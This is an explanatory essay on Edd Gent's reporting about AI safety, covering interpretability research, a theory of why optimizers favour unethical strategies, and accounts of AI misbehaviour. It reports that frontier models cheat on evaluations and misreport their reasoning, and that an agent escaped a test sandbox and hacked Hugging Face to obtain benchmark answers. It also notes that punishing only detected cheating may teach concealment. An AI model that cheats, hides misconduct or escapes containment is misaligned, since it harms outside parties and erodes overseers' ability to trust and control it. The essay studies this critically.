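# Edd Gent's reporting on AI safety, alignment and risk research

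## Who Edd Gent is and how he covers AI

Edd Gent is a British freelance journalist who lives in India and writes about science and technology. He has a degree in politics and international relations and the senior reporter's qualification from the National Council for the Training of Journalists, which sets the standard professional exams for news reporters in Britain. He lists his interests as engineering, computing and biology, particularly where they overlap. His author's note at Live Science, a science news site, describes them as "the wackier fringes of computer science, engineering, bioscience and science policy".

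None of these descriptions include AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Gent covers it as a generalist, with a reporter's training and no specialist stake in the field's disputes. His articles therefore show what happens to safety research when an outsider has to explain it briefly to people who have never heard of it.

### Where he publishes

SingularityHub, one of Gent's regular outlets, belongs to Singularity Group, the company that grew out of Singularity University. Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, both well-known technology optimists, founded the university in 2008 to teach business people and entrepreneurs about fast-moving fields. The site concentrates on technological breakthroughs, such as new chips, gene therapies and more capable robots. That focus probably affects what Gent writes there, because a study in which an AI system misbehaves needs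 a stronger case for coverage than one in which a system does something impressive.

Live Science covers subjects from archaeology to physics for a general audience. Gent has written news for the site, along with many explainers and histories, including "What is artificial intelligence (AI)?" and an article on 12 important moments in the history of AI.

The third main outlet, *MIT Technology Review*, began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1899. It describes itself as an independent media company that explains new technologies and their commercial, social and political effects. Gent's recent pieces for it are features about a question or a person, which leave room for several sources who disagree. A news story about a single paper has much less room, so it would be unfair to judge the two by the same standard. Gent has also written for *New Scientist* and *IEEE Spectrum*, the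 magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

### How little of his work is about AI safety

The SingularityHub archive page for May to October 2023 lists 20 of Gent's articles, none with a title about AI risk. On May 30, early in that period, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers around the world covered the statement, whose signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

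The count covers only titles at one outlet. An article whose title is about a new model may still include a paragraph on the model's dangers, and another SingularityHub writer may have been assigned the extinction statement that week. Still, someone who read only Gent's headlines there during the summer of 2023 would not have learned about the argument.

His author pages elsewhere show a similar mix of subjects. The more recent of his two Live Science pages lists 19 titles, four of them about AI: the explainer, the history, a program that reads captchas (the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots) and a neural network that calculates the orbits of three bodies. Four titles are about weapons and military threats, three about spaceflight and three about quantum computing. The older page adds three early stories, one on AI and two on robotics. MIT Technology Review lists seven pieces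 from 2015 to 2019. Six profile innovators, such as an engineer who treats dirty wastewater and a biologist who reprograms white blood cells to fight cancer, and the seventh is about machines that learn language inside virtual worlds. MIT Technology Review Italia lists five features, two of them about AI.

That makes 34 titles, eight of them about AI and none about danger from AI. The closest is a March 2024 feature in the Italian edition about the technology industry's failure to agree on what "open-source AI" means. The dispute is over how much of a model a company must release before it can use the label, and the summary presents it as a question of who gets to shape the technology's future. The feature is relevant to AI governance, but it concerns who controls AI rather than the risk that a system might escape control altogether.

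It is harder to say whether the share grew in 2025 and 2026. The only listing that extends that far is again MIT Technology Review Italia's, which has nothing from 2025 and a January 2026 profile of Nandan Nilekani, the creator of India's biometric identity system Aadhaar. The listing shows no turn toward AI safety, but its five features over six and a half years are too few to reveal one. There was certainly more to report. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, described leading models that already deceived people and cheated on their tasks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, so he is not a neutral judge of the subject's importance. Still, a reporter looking for new results would have found far more in this area than in 2023. Gent did write about black boxes, misbehaving systems and expert warnings, but those articles are a small part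 of his large and varied output.

### The form of a Gent news story

Most of his research news follows a pattern common in science journalism. He takes one new study and opens with the result in plain terms, then explains the problem and why earlier attempts to solve it fell short. Next he describes what the researchers did and found, usually with a number or two and a quotation. He then adds a caveat and ends with a judgment about what the work might lead to.

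The pattern suits some kinds of science very well. In 2015 Gent reported for Live Science on an AI system that, in the words of the site's summary, "solved a puzzle that has eluded scientists for more than 100 years". The puzzle was how a small freshwater flatworm regrows lost body parts. The researchers, Daniel Lobo and Michael Levin, had written a program that proposed networks of interacting genes, simulated what each network would do to a worm after an injury, and compared the outcome with published experiments. It kept the networks that matched best, altered them at random, and repeated the process until one fitted. The research offered an old mystery for the background, a clear result, and an obvious caveat, since a model that reproduces known experiments is a strong hypothesis about the worm but may still be wrong.

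Safety research is harder to cover this way. Its results often take the form "under these conditions, the system did this", and most of their meaning depends on the conditions. For example, researchers may have told the model to pursue a goal at any cost, or trained it to misbehave so that they could study the misbehavior. Missing the caveat in the flatworm story leaves a reader somewhat too impressed, but missing one in a safety story may lead a reader to believe that a product on the market does something it has done only in a test designed to provoke it.

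Gent also writes Live Science articles that check frightening claims already in the news. One, on US Air Force precautions against electromagnetic pulse attacks, has the question "Should we worry?" in its headline. Another covers an explosion off Russia's Arctic coast that some people had blamed on a nuclear-powered missile, and its summary ends with the question of whether the details add up. The summary of a third, on a Russian hypersonic weapon, begins with a joke that recent warnings may have had readers running for the bomb shelter, then turns to what the weapon is and how it works. This habit of checking is useful in covering AI risk, where frightening claims are common, but a writer who always starts from an alarm can begin to assume that the calm view is the informed one.

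### Four terms

A *black box* is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they do not understand. The developers of a neural network can usually print out all the billions of numbers that make up the model and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It ranges from a chatbot that flatters people because they reward flattery to a system that works against its operators. It differs from misuse, where a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm and the system does what that person wants.

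*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes automatic tests may find that it can tamper with the tests. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans describes a model that Anthropic trained in a setting where it learned to cheat on coding tasks. The cheating spread into broader misalignment, and the model attempted sabotage when the company put it to work on a real codebase for safety research. A reporter who explains only the cheating leaves out the more important point, which is that it can lead to behavior like this.

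*Catastrophic risk* is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Misalignment and misuse are two possible causes. Most of the misalignment researchers have observed is far less severe, and the debate is over how much evidence these small cases provide about catastrophic ones.

### How to read the framing

Framing is the set of choices that shape how a reader interprets a finding. Two reporters can get every fact right and still leave their readers with opposite impressions. Most of an article's framing shows in the headline, the verbs, where the caveat appears, whether the article includes an outside critic, and the last paragraph.

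An article's headline shows how the outlet promoted the story, but of all the article's parts it deserves the least weight as evidence of what Gent thought. Editors write most headlines, and a freelance who files from another country may see the final version only when the public does. The flatworm story ran under "Look Out, Scientists!", a joke about machines taking over laboratories that the summary below it doesn't repeat. The features in the Italian edition have Italian headlines and section labels such as "Ethics and Technology", which the edition applied to both the open-source AI piece and one about food delivery apps. Headlines can also change after publication. SingularityHub's *Google DeepMind AI Decodes the Genome a Million ‘Letters’ at a Time* (2026), by another writer, has a web address that still contains "alphago", the name of DeepMind's program for the board game Go, presumably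 because someone corrected that mistake in the original headline.

Verbs are more revealing, because there are so many of them and a writer chooses most without much thought. It matters whether a model "lied" or "gave a false answer", and whether a study "proves", "suggests" or "found in one test". In the headline of the three-body story, AI "just cracked" a problem that had perplexed astronomers since Newton. The story was about a 2019 paper by Philip Breen and colleagues, who had trained a neural network on orbits that a conventional program had already calculated. The network then predicted new orbits up to 100 million times faster than that program, but only for three bodies of equal mass that start from rest, and over a limited period. That is a remarkable gain in speed on a restricted version of the problem, but "cracked" suggests a general solution, which nobody had.

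The position of a caveat such as the restriction to equal masses matters because many readers stop before the end of a story. News stories put the most important material first, so a caveat in the final third is normal and not necessarily a sign of carelessness. But if the conditions of an experiment change what the result means, they belong beside the result. Readers of Gent's safety stories can check how many paragraphs separate the two.

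An outside critic is a person with relevant knowledge who had no part in the study. Researchers tend to believe in their own work, and companies that publish safety findings about their own models have commercial reasons to look candid or to make their products seem powerful. A story that quotes only the team behind a paper may be accurate but leave readers unaware that other experts doubt the work. Short deadlines make it hard to fit in calls to outside critics, but the story still lacks their views.

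All of this depends on distinguishing Gent's own statements from other people's. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans talks of a knob that researchers can turn to increase or decrease "evil" in a model. As a quotation, this is one researcher's shorthand for a measurable change in behavior, but a reporter who used the same words in his own voice would be stating that the machine is evil. When Gent quotes or paraphrases a researcher, he shows that he thought the view worth a reader's time, not that he shares it. A writer who is not worried at all may still quote three worried scientists in an article.

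Gent's own view is most likely to appear in the last paragraph of an article. By then he has reported the news, and convention allows a reporter a sentence or two of assessment, such as that the technique is far from practical use or that companies should take the result seriously. Gent has put his name to any unattributed judgment there, even if an editor helped with the wording. When he ends with a quote from a researcher, he has chosen the quote, but the opinion is the researcher's.

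## Reporting on research that looks inside AI models

Gent was writing about how hard it is to understand AI models well before chatbots made this a public concern. In February 2018 SingularityHub published his article "Why Google DeepMind Is Putting AI on the Psychologist's Couch", about DeepMind's research tool Psychlab. Psychlab is a virtual room where an AI agent faces a screen and takes tests that psychologists give to people, such as finding an odd shape among distractors. Researchers vary the tests and infer from the responses what sort of process produces them, without examining the agent's internals. The DeepMind team found that one agent learned about large objects faster than small ones. They gave it a rough equivalent of the fovea, the small area of sharp vision at the center of the human eye, and its performance improved.

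In his April 2019 article "Where Should We Draw the Line Between Rejecting and Embracing Black Box AI?", Gent asked which decisions people can reasonably leave to a system they don't understand. That month Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in the journal *Science* that an unexplained answer is acceptable when mistakes have minor consequences, as in targeted advertising. She argued that it can also be acceptable when mistakes have serious consequences, if the system gets better results than any alternative.

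Psychlab tests AI systems without looking inside them, and the 2019 question assumes that their inner workings are hidden. Both approaches rely on a system's past behavior, which is a weak guide if the system behaves well in tests but differently elsewhere. This is one reason safety researchers want to see the computation itself, which is the subject of Gent's two later articles.

### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

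The obvious way to look inside a neural network is to study its neurons one at a time. A neuron is a unit whose activity is a single number, so a researcher can collect the inputs that produce the highest numbers and see what they have in common. In early image models, the results were often baffling. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the best-known case, a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things *polysemantic*.

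The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten notes that if each neuron stood for one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could hold at most 1,000 concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed how a small network can exceed that limit by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. They called the concepts *features*, and in one example two neurons hold five of them.

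The activity of the two neurons defines a point on a flat sheet, with one neuron setting the horizontal position and the other the vertical. Each of the five features has an arrow from the center, and the arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's arrow. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, its own arrow gives a reading of 1. The two neighboring arrows give false readings of about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, and the two on the far side give about −0.81. The network sets negative readings to zero, and a threshold of 0.31 removes the other false readings. Slightly longer arrows compensate for what the threshold subtracts from the true reading.

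The scheme fails when two features appear together, because their false readings add up. It therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur, which is true of most concepts. The drawback is that each neuron takes part in several features, so a person who studies one neuron sees them mixed together.

If networks do this, researchers have to find the directions that represent features before they can interpret the network's activity. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express that activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In May 2024, Anthropic applied the method to one of its Claude models and extracted millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers kept that feature highly active, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

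### Tracing how one concept leads to another

A list of features shows which concepts are active but not how the model gets from a question to an answer. Gent's 2025 article "What Anthropic Researchers Found After Reading Claude's 'Mind' Surprised Them" covered two papers on that problem, which Willison identifies in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. *Circuit Tracing* introduces a method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

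A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains neurons and a part called attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The Anthropic team first trained a substitute for the neurons, made of features that are active only a few at a time. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

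In tests on a smaller model, the best substitute matched the original's next token only about half the time. The researchers therefore patch the substitute separately for every prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention pattern, and hold that pattern fixed in the substitute. At every step, they also add back the difference between the substitute's output and the original's as an "error" term. The patched substitute then reproduces the original's answer to that prompt exactly.

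With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The input to a feature is the sum of these contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms, plus a constant. The researchers work backward from the answer through these sums, draw the result as a network of arrows called the *attribution graph*, and discard the connections that contribute little. People then look at the text that activates each remaining feature, name the feature, and group features that seem to do the same thing.

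A graph like this is a hypothesis, because the substitute might reach the right answer in a different way from the original. So the team turns a group of features up or down in the original model and checks whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, when Claude is given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step is real.

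Gent picked results that bear on common assumptions about chatbots. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's own summary, raised the question of which language, if any, Claude uses internally. The researchers gave the model the same request in English, French and Chinese and found that many of the same features were active each time, with separate features selecting the language of the reply. Gent also reported an experiment on rhyme. The model received a line of verse ending in "grab it", and features for the word "rabbit" became active before it had written any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit" instead. This counts against the idea that a model only ever looks one word ahead. Gent attributed the stronger interpretation, that models plan, to the researchers.

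The result most relevant to safety was about arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the sum and one to work out its last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A model's account of its own reasoning can evidently be fluent and wrong, which is a problem for anyone hoping to supervise AI systems by asking them to explain themselves. Gent included the result and the researchers' point that it affects efforts to make models trustworthy.

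The method has serious limits. It gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The graphs hold attention fixed, so they can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another, which is sometimes the interesting part. The error terms stand for computation that nobody has interpreted. Even a prompt of a few dozen words can take a person several hours to work through. Gent told readers near the end, after the findings, that the picture was incomplete and that tracing one prompt could take hours. That is enough for a reader who wants the gist, but including the success rate would have changed how the findings look, because the rhyme and the sum come from the minority of cases in which the method worked.

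Gent's claims for the research were still modest compared with other coverage that week. Kahn (2025) opened his *Fortune* story, *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*, with Anthropic's researchers saying they had made a fundamental breakthrough. Gent presented the papers as a further step after the company's 2024 work. The headline on his article does refer to reading Claude's mind, but it puts "mind" in quotation marks, and Anthropic had already used similar language, with "thoughts" in the title of its own post.

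### The cat and car neuron, seven years later

These methods all rest on the assumption that a network's own neurons are unreadable. On October 26, 2026, SingularityHub published Gent's "Is AI Really a Black Box? Neural Networks May Be Easier to Understand Than ...", about an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability startup Goodfire that disputes this assumption. Cammarata had done much to spread the assumption himself, having helped to assemble the early evidence for polysemantic neurons while at OpenAI.

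In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, the image model that supplied the classic examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, *MIT Technology Review* described his new account of the famous neuron, in which it responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. On this reading, the neuron detects one feature, and people had mistaken two examples of it for two separate features.

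That argument is weak on its own, because anyone who looks long enough at any two kinds of object will find a shape they share. The explanation needs a test, such as checking whether a bare V activates the neuron and whether cats and cars still activate it when the V is obscured.

The essay is stronger when it discusses a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, found in 2019. In it, a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a group of dog neurons. They took this to be superposition, with the network storing the car signal in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure, so a large theory has very little evidence of this kind.

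He also retrained the model with design improvements that engineers had since adopted for other reasons, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that made sense to a human observer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated concepts because they have too few neurons, the smallest versions should mix them the most. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. This is the essay's most direct evidence against superposition, though it comes from an image model much simpler than the systems people worry about.

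For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each direction counts as a separate pole. A neuron that responds to one subject when positive and something unrelated when negative would therefore count as two clean poles, so "90% of neurons" is a less precise way to state the result.

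Much also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, which an auditor could count as one job or several. Cammarata believes most such cases arise through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's job branches out during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think the first and last were unrelated jobs.

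Cammarata writes that he included the 90% figure because early reviewers felt lost without a number, and he advises against relying on it too heavily. In an earlier project that he started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. The gap partly reflects better tools and newer models, but the standard also changed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

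### A worked example of framing

Gent called the essay "provocative", which describes its effect on other researchers and would be accurate whether or not Cammarata turned out to be right. Gent was similarly careful in writing that models "may be" more interpretable than people had thought. This matches the essay, which is presented as a working hypothesis despite its unqualified title. The headline, which an editor may have written, starts with a question and keeps the "may".

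Other outlets covered the essay more dramatically. *MIT Technology Review* ran its report on October 19 under a headline about an "explosive claim" that had "upended the AI world". The technology news site Futurism used the same adjective in its headline, *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026), and wrote in its summary that, according to the essay, people can "precisely map" how models think. Cammarata's percentages, whose thresholds shift, are less precise than that. In the summary of *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), IBTimes UK described Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as disputing the claim and "splitting the field". According to *Media Monitor*, Nanda found the work interesting but thought it changed little about the overall state of interpretability, which is a lukewarm response and weak evidence of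 a split.

Gent's article appeared a week after the *MIT Technology Review* report, when the main objections were already public. Experts disagreed enough to justify the cautious wording "may be". Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata himself conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

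"Hunch" seems harsh for an essay that includes retrained networks, but it fairly describes the step from those networks to frontier language models. Hilton's objection is more serious. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be true, because they measure different things. Naming what each neuron responds to is a useful start, but it doesn't by itself explain a model's answer, which comes from thousands of neurons acting together.

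Gent's boldest framing choice was to link the opacity of AI models to recent hacking by AI agents, which had been widely covered since the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The link gives general readers a reason to care about a dispute over neurons, and it was a natural one to make that autumn. *Media Monitor* notes that *MIT Technology Review* set the essay against the same background, a summer in which companies' agents had escaped containment and disrupted the public internet, often without the companies' knowledge.

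The connection is loose, because a company that doesn't know its agents are on the internet has failed to monitor its network traffic, and it could fix that without understanding the model's neurons. Interpretability would instead help operators tell, in advance or from inside the model as it runs, that an agent is about to do something they would forbid. Clean neurons might make a tool for this easier to build, but the essay doesn't provide one.

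The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. The money involved is a reason to want tests by people outside the company, though it doesn't make the essay wrong.

### What the tests have found since

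Soon afterwards, in November 2026, Curt Tigges and other Goodfire researchers published some tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong (testingthewaters, 2026), summarizes the companion's main claims: that a small share of neurons accounts for most of the model's computation at any moment, that most neurons have a single combination of context and purpose, and that automatically written descriptions of neurons can predict when they will be active.

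The first claim comes from an experiment on a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialized blocks of neurons, called experts. In each layer the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took that 2.9% as a fixed allowance and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within it. In all four families of conventional models in the test, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number in use still grew, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. This leaves Cammarata's estimate standing, since a neuron can have one clear job however many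 others are active beside it. It does support Hilton's side of the argument, because the amount that a person would have to follow for each word grows with the model.

In a critique of the research, testingthewaters points out that one of its purposes is to anticipate harmful behavior that nobody has yet seen. For that purpose, the choice of text used to study a neuron is crucial, because a description that fits on ordinary web pages may fail on the rare input that leads a model to do something dangerous. The critic also points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished designs.

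Anthropic, which had done more than any other company to develop the alternative to reading neurons, also returned to studying them. In "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" (November 2026), its researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. This partly supports Cammarata's view, which the team had no obvious reason to favor. But the finding is narrower than his claim, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts in different contexts.

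On December 3, Jack Lindsey, who led the second tracing paper Gent covered in 2025, announced a change of priorities for Anthropic's interpretability team. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the team would now concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Lindsey was more hopeful about tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Some of the monitors on Anthropic's working systems are already based on these tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

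## Reporting on AI misbehavior and expert warnings

Because tools for reading a model's internal activity remain unreliable, people have to judge the danger from theories about why a system would misbehave, tests, real incidents and expert opinion. Gent covered one such theory in "AI Behaving Badly: New Model Could Help AI Make More Ethical Choices" (SingularityHub, July 2020). The "model" in the headline is mathematical. *An unethical optimization principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2020) uses it to show why a program that searches for the most profitable strategy can end up with an unethical one, even if nobody intended that and very few of the available strategies are unethical.

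### Why an optimizer favors unethical strategies

One of the paper's examples is car insurance. A strategy here is a rule for setting a customer's price based on what the insurer knows about them, and the program looks for the rule with the highest return. In 2018 a British newspaper reported that several insurers quoted noticeably higher premiums for a driver named Mohammed Smith than for one named John Smith, with every other detail identical. A rule that does this may look profitable, but the insurer could face fines, lawsuits and lost business if customers or regulators find out.

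Beale and colleagues write the true return on a strategy as T = A − C + Q. A is the apparent return, which the program tries to maximize. C is the cost of any later penalty, and Q covers all other errors in the forecast. C is zero for an ethical strategy. The program has no information about C. According to *Ethics and AI*, a summary from EPFL, the Swiss university where one of the four researchers works, the program also has no moral sense to help it tell ethical strategies from unethical ones.

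Rearranging the equation gives A = (T − Q) + C. If T − Q follows the same distribution for both kinds of strategy, the average apparent return is higher for unethical strategies by the average penalty. Penalties also vary between strategies, which usually makes the apparent returns of unethical strategies more spread out.

The extra spread matters a great deal to a program that takes only the best strategy it finds. Suppose ethical and unethical strategies have the same average return and both follow a bell curve, but the unethical returns are 20% more spread out. An unethical strategy is then about twice as likely as an ethical one to beat the average by two standard deviations of the ethical returns, and about 54 times as likely to beat it by five. The best return tends to rise as the program tries more strategies, so the best strategy becomes more likely to be unethical. If 1% of the strategies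 are unethical, the best of a thousand is unethical about 5% of the time, and the best of a million roughly a quarter of the time.

To measure the effect, Beale and colleagues define an *unethical odds ratio*, Υ. If η is the share of available strategies that are unethical, and p is the probability that the program picks one of them, then

Υ = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)].

A ratio of 1 means the search is no more likely than a random pick to produce an unethical strategy. If 1% of strategies are unethical, the odds that a random pick is unethical are 1 to 99. A ratio of 10 raises those odds to 10 to 99 for the search, a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. If 5% of strategies are unethical, the same ratio gives a probability of 10/29, or about 34%.

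The ratio's maximum size depends on how common extreme returns are. If returns follow a bell curve and unethical strategies have either a higher average return or a wider spread, the ratio has no upper limit. The chance of an unethical choice then approaches 100% as the number of strategies grows, no matter how small the share of unethical ones.

The result is different for fat-tailed returns, where extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve. In the standard example, the Pareto distribution, the chance that a return exceeds some high level x falls in proportion to x raised to the power −ν. If unethical returns are more spread out by a factor of 1 + γ, they are (1 + γ)^ν times as likely to exceed any very high level. This factor is the same at all such levels, so the odds ratio settles at that value. With ν = 7, a spread 5% wider gives a ratio of about 1.4, and a spread 50% wider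 gives about 17. If 1% of strategies are unethical, a ratio of 17 means the program picks one of them about 15% of the time. A higher average return makes no difference in the limit, because it is tiny compared with the extreme values the program is choosing among.

### How far the theory goes

Beale and colleagues describe their setup as "deliberately oversimplified", and their result depends heavily on the assumption about T − Q, which is that unethical strategies are about as profitable as ethical ones after penalties. If penalties are too light to cancel the extra profit, the program has an even stronger incentive to choose an unethical strategy. But if unethical strategies look no more profitable than others before penalties, and their returns vary no more, the effect disappears. The theory therefore applies when breaking the rules appears profitable, which is common enough in business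 to make the warning useful.

The definition of "unethical" is also narrow, covering only strategies that customers, regulators or other affected people might later penalize. A strategy that harms people who never find out, or who have no power to object, has a C of zero and counts as ethical. This definition makes the mathematics possible, but it excludes some of the cases that someone worried about serious harm from AI would probably care about most.

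For their main results, Beale and colleagues also treat strategies as independent draws. In practice, similar strategies tend to have similar returns, so a million small variations on one pricing rule provide much less variety than a million separate rules. They discuss this problem, but fully accounting for it would require knowing how returns vary across all the strategies, which a company is unlikely to know.

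Because checking every strategy by hand would be impractical, the researchers advise people who supervise such systems to rank a large sample by apparent return and inspect the top of the list, where unethical strategies should be unusually common. Supervisors can then use the share of unethical strategies they find there to estimate the share in the whole set. For example, if 20 of the top 100 are unethical and the odds ratio is 10, the overall estimate is about 2.4%. The researchers warn against trusting the precision of such estimates, since the odds ratio is uncertain. They also suggest that developers may need to redesign the search so that it explicitly rejects unethical outcomes.

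The headline on Gent's article slightly overstates what the method does. The method gives compliance staff and regulators a better idea of where to look, but it doesn't give a program any new ability to recognize an unethical choice, so the ethical improvement depends on what those people do next. "AI Behaving Badly" is also an odd label for a result that applies to any powerful search for profit. To show how large penalties can be, the paper cites more than $276 billion that authorities had imposed on banks for misconduct, all of which came too early to involve AI.

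### Cheating in tests of current models

In 2020 this was a theory about pricing software. The closest evidence from today's language models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced systems. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorized means, which includes reward hacking. Every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it, and cheating occurred in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

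These tests resemble the situation that Beale and colleagues describe. The score counts correct answers without penalizing improper ways of getting them, cheating can produce a high score, and a capable model tries many approaches. But AISI did not measure the share of possible approaches that involve cheating, so its finding is consistent with the theory but does not test the formula. The finding that every model attempted to cheat also does not show how often they did, since a model that tried once in a thousand runs would count the same as one that tried in half of them.

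The program in the 2020 paper picks an unethical strategy because it has no information about the penalty. The comparison fails here because a current language model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including many descriptions of cheating and why people object to it. Missing information is therefore a much less convincing explanation for its behavior, and telling it the rules may not be enough.

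The obvious remedy in the paper is to include the expected penalty in what the program maximizes. This works if the penalty depends on the act itself. But if the penalty applies only when someone discovers the act, breaking the rules and hiding the evidence carries a lower expected penalty than breaking them openly, and a strong enough search may favor it. Developers who punish only the cheating they catch could therefore make cheating harder to catch. The institute's finding that models did not reliably report their own cheating doesn't prove that this has happened, because a model could fail to report for more innocent reasons. But as with Claude's account of its arithmetic, evaluators can't rely on a model's account of how it got a result.

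Cheating also makes the tests less reliable. A company testing whether a model has a dangerous ability may get a high score from a model that lacks the ability but found a shortcut. The shortcut may be more worrying than the ability itself, especially if it takes the model outside the test.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face to obtain a benchmark's hidden answers. According to Scientific American, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit known software vulnerabilities, when the agent got out of a supposedly isolated environment and reached the internet. Gent's October 2026 article on black boxes links to SingularityHub's report of the incident, "OpenAI Agent Breaks Free and Hacks Hugging Face".

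The models in the test were assigned to hack, and OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacks because it wanted to see everything the models could do. In the terms of the 2020 paper, the company had increased the share of forbidden strategies available to the program while leaving the score unchanged. An ordinary customer's model would have had more restrictions and a different job. But the damage reached Hugging Face, a real company that had no part in the test. The artificial setting, which researchers can often cite to answer alarm about a safety experiment, is therefore a much weaker defense here.

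An expert quoted by Scientific American said of the agent, "It was asked to do something, and it did it. It's not gone rogue." In this view, the agent left the test environment to cheat at its task by getting the answers. The phrase "breaks free" instead makes it sound as if the agent wanted to escape. The known facts support the expert's reading, because an agent that wanted freedom for its own sake would have had little reason to look for the answers to a benchmark.

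Developers can respond to an agent that cheats to improve its score by changing how they score it, isolating it better and monitoring its network traffic. Those measures might also work for a while on an agent with a lasting goal that conflicts with the developers' goals, but that agent would have a reason to look for ways around them. Calling both cases "going rogue" makes it harder for readers to tell them apart.

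Still, the plainer explanation is only partly reassuring. AI safety researchers have long argued that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, because these are useful for almost any goal. They call this *instrumental convergence*. The agent that reached the internet to get test answers is a small example, and it broke into a company's systems without needing to be hostile. Its motive would make little difference to the victim, and a much more capable system could do far more harm for an equally trivial reason.

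AISI reported that agents using models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorized actions online during one of its evaluations. Scientific American's headline, *AI agents went rogue again*, repeated the phrase "went rogue", which an expert in the magazine's earlier coverage had rejected, and added that there was "a heap of deception" this time. Deception makes such an incident more serious, but it doesn't show that an agent has turned against its operators. A model can give people false information because that helps it finish a task, and the people overseeing it will lose track of what it is doing whether or not it has a larger plan.

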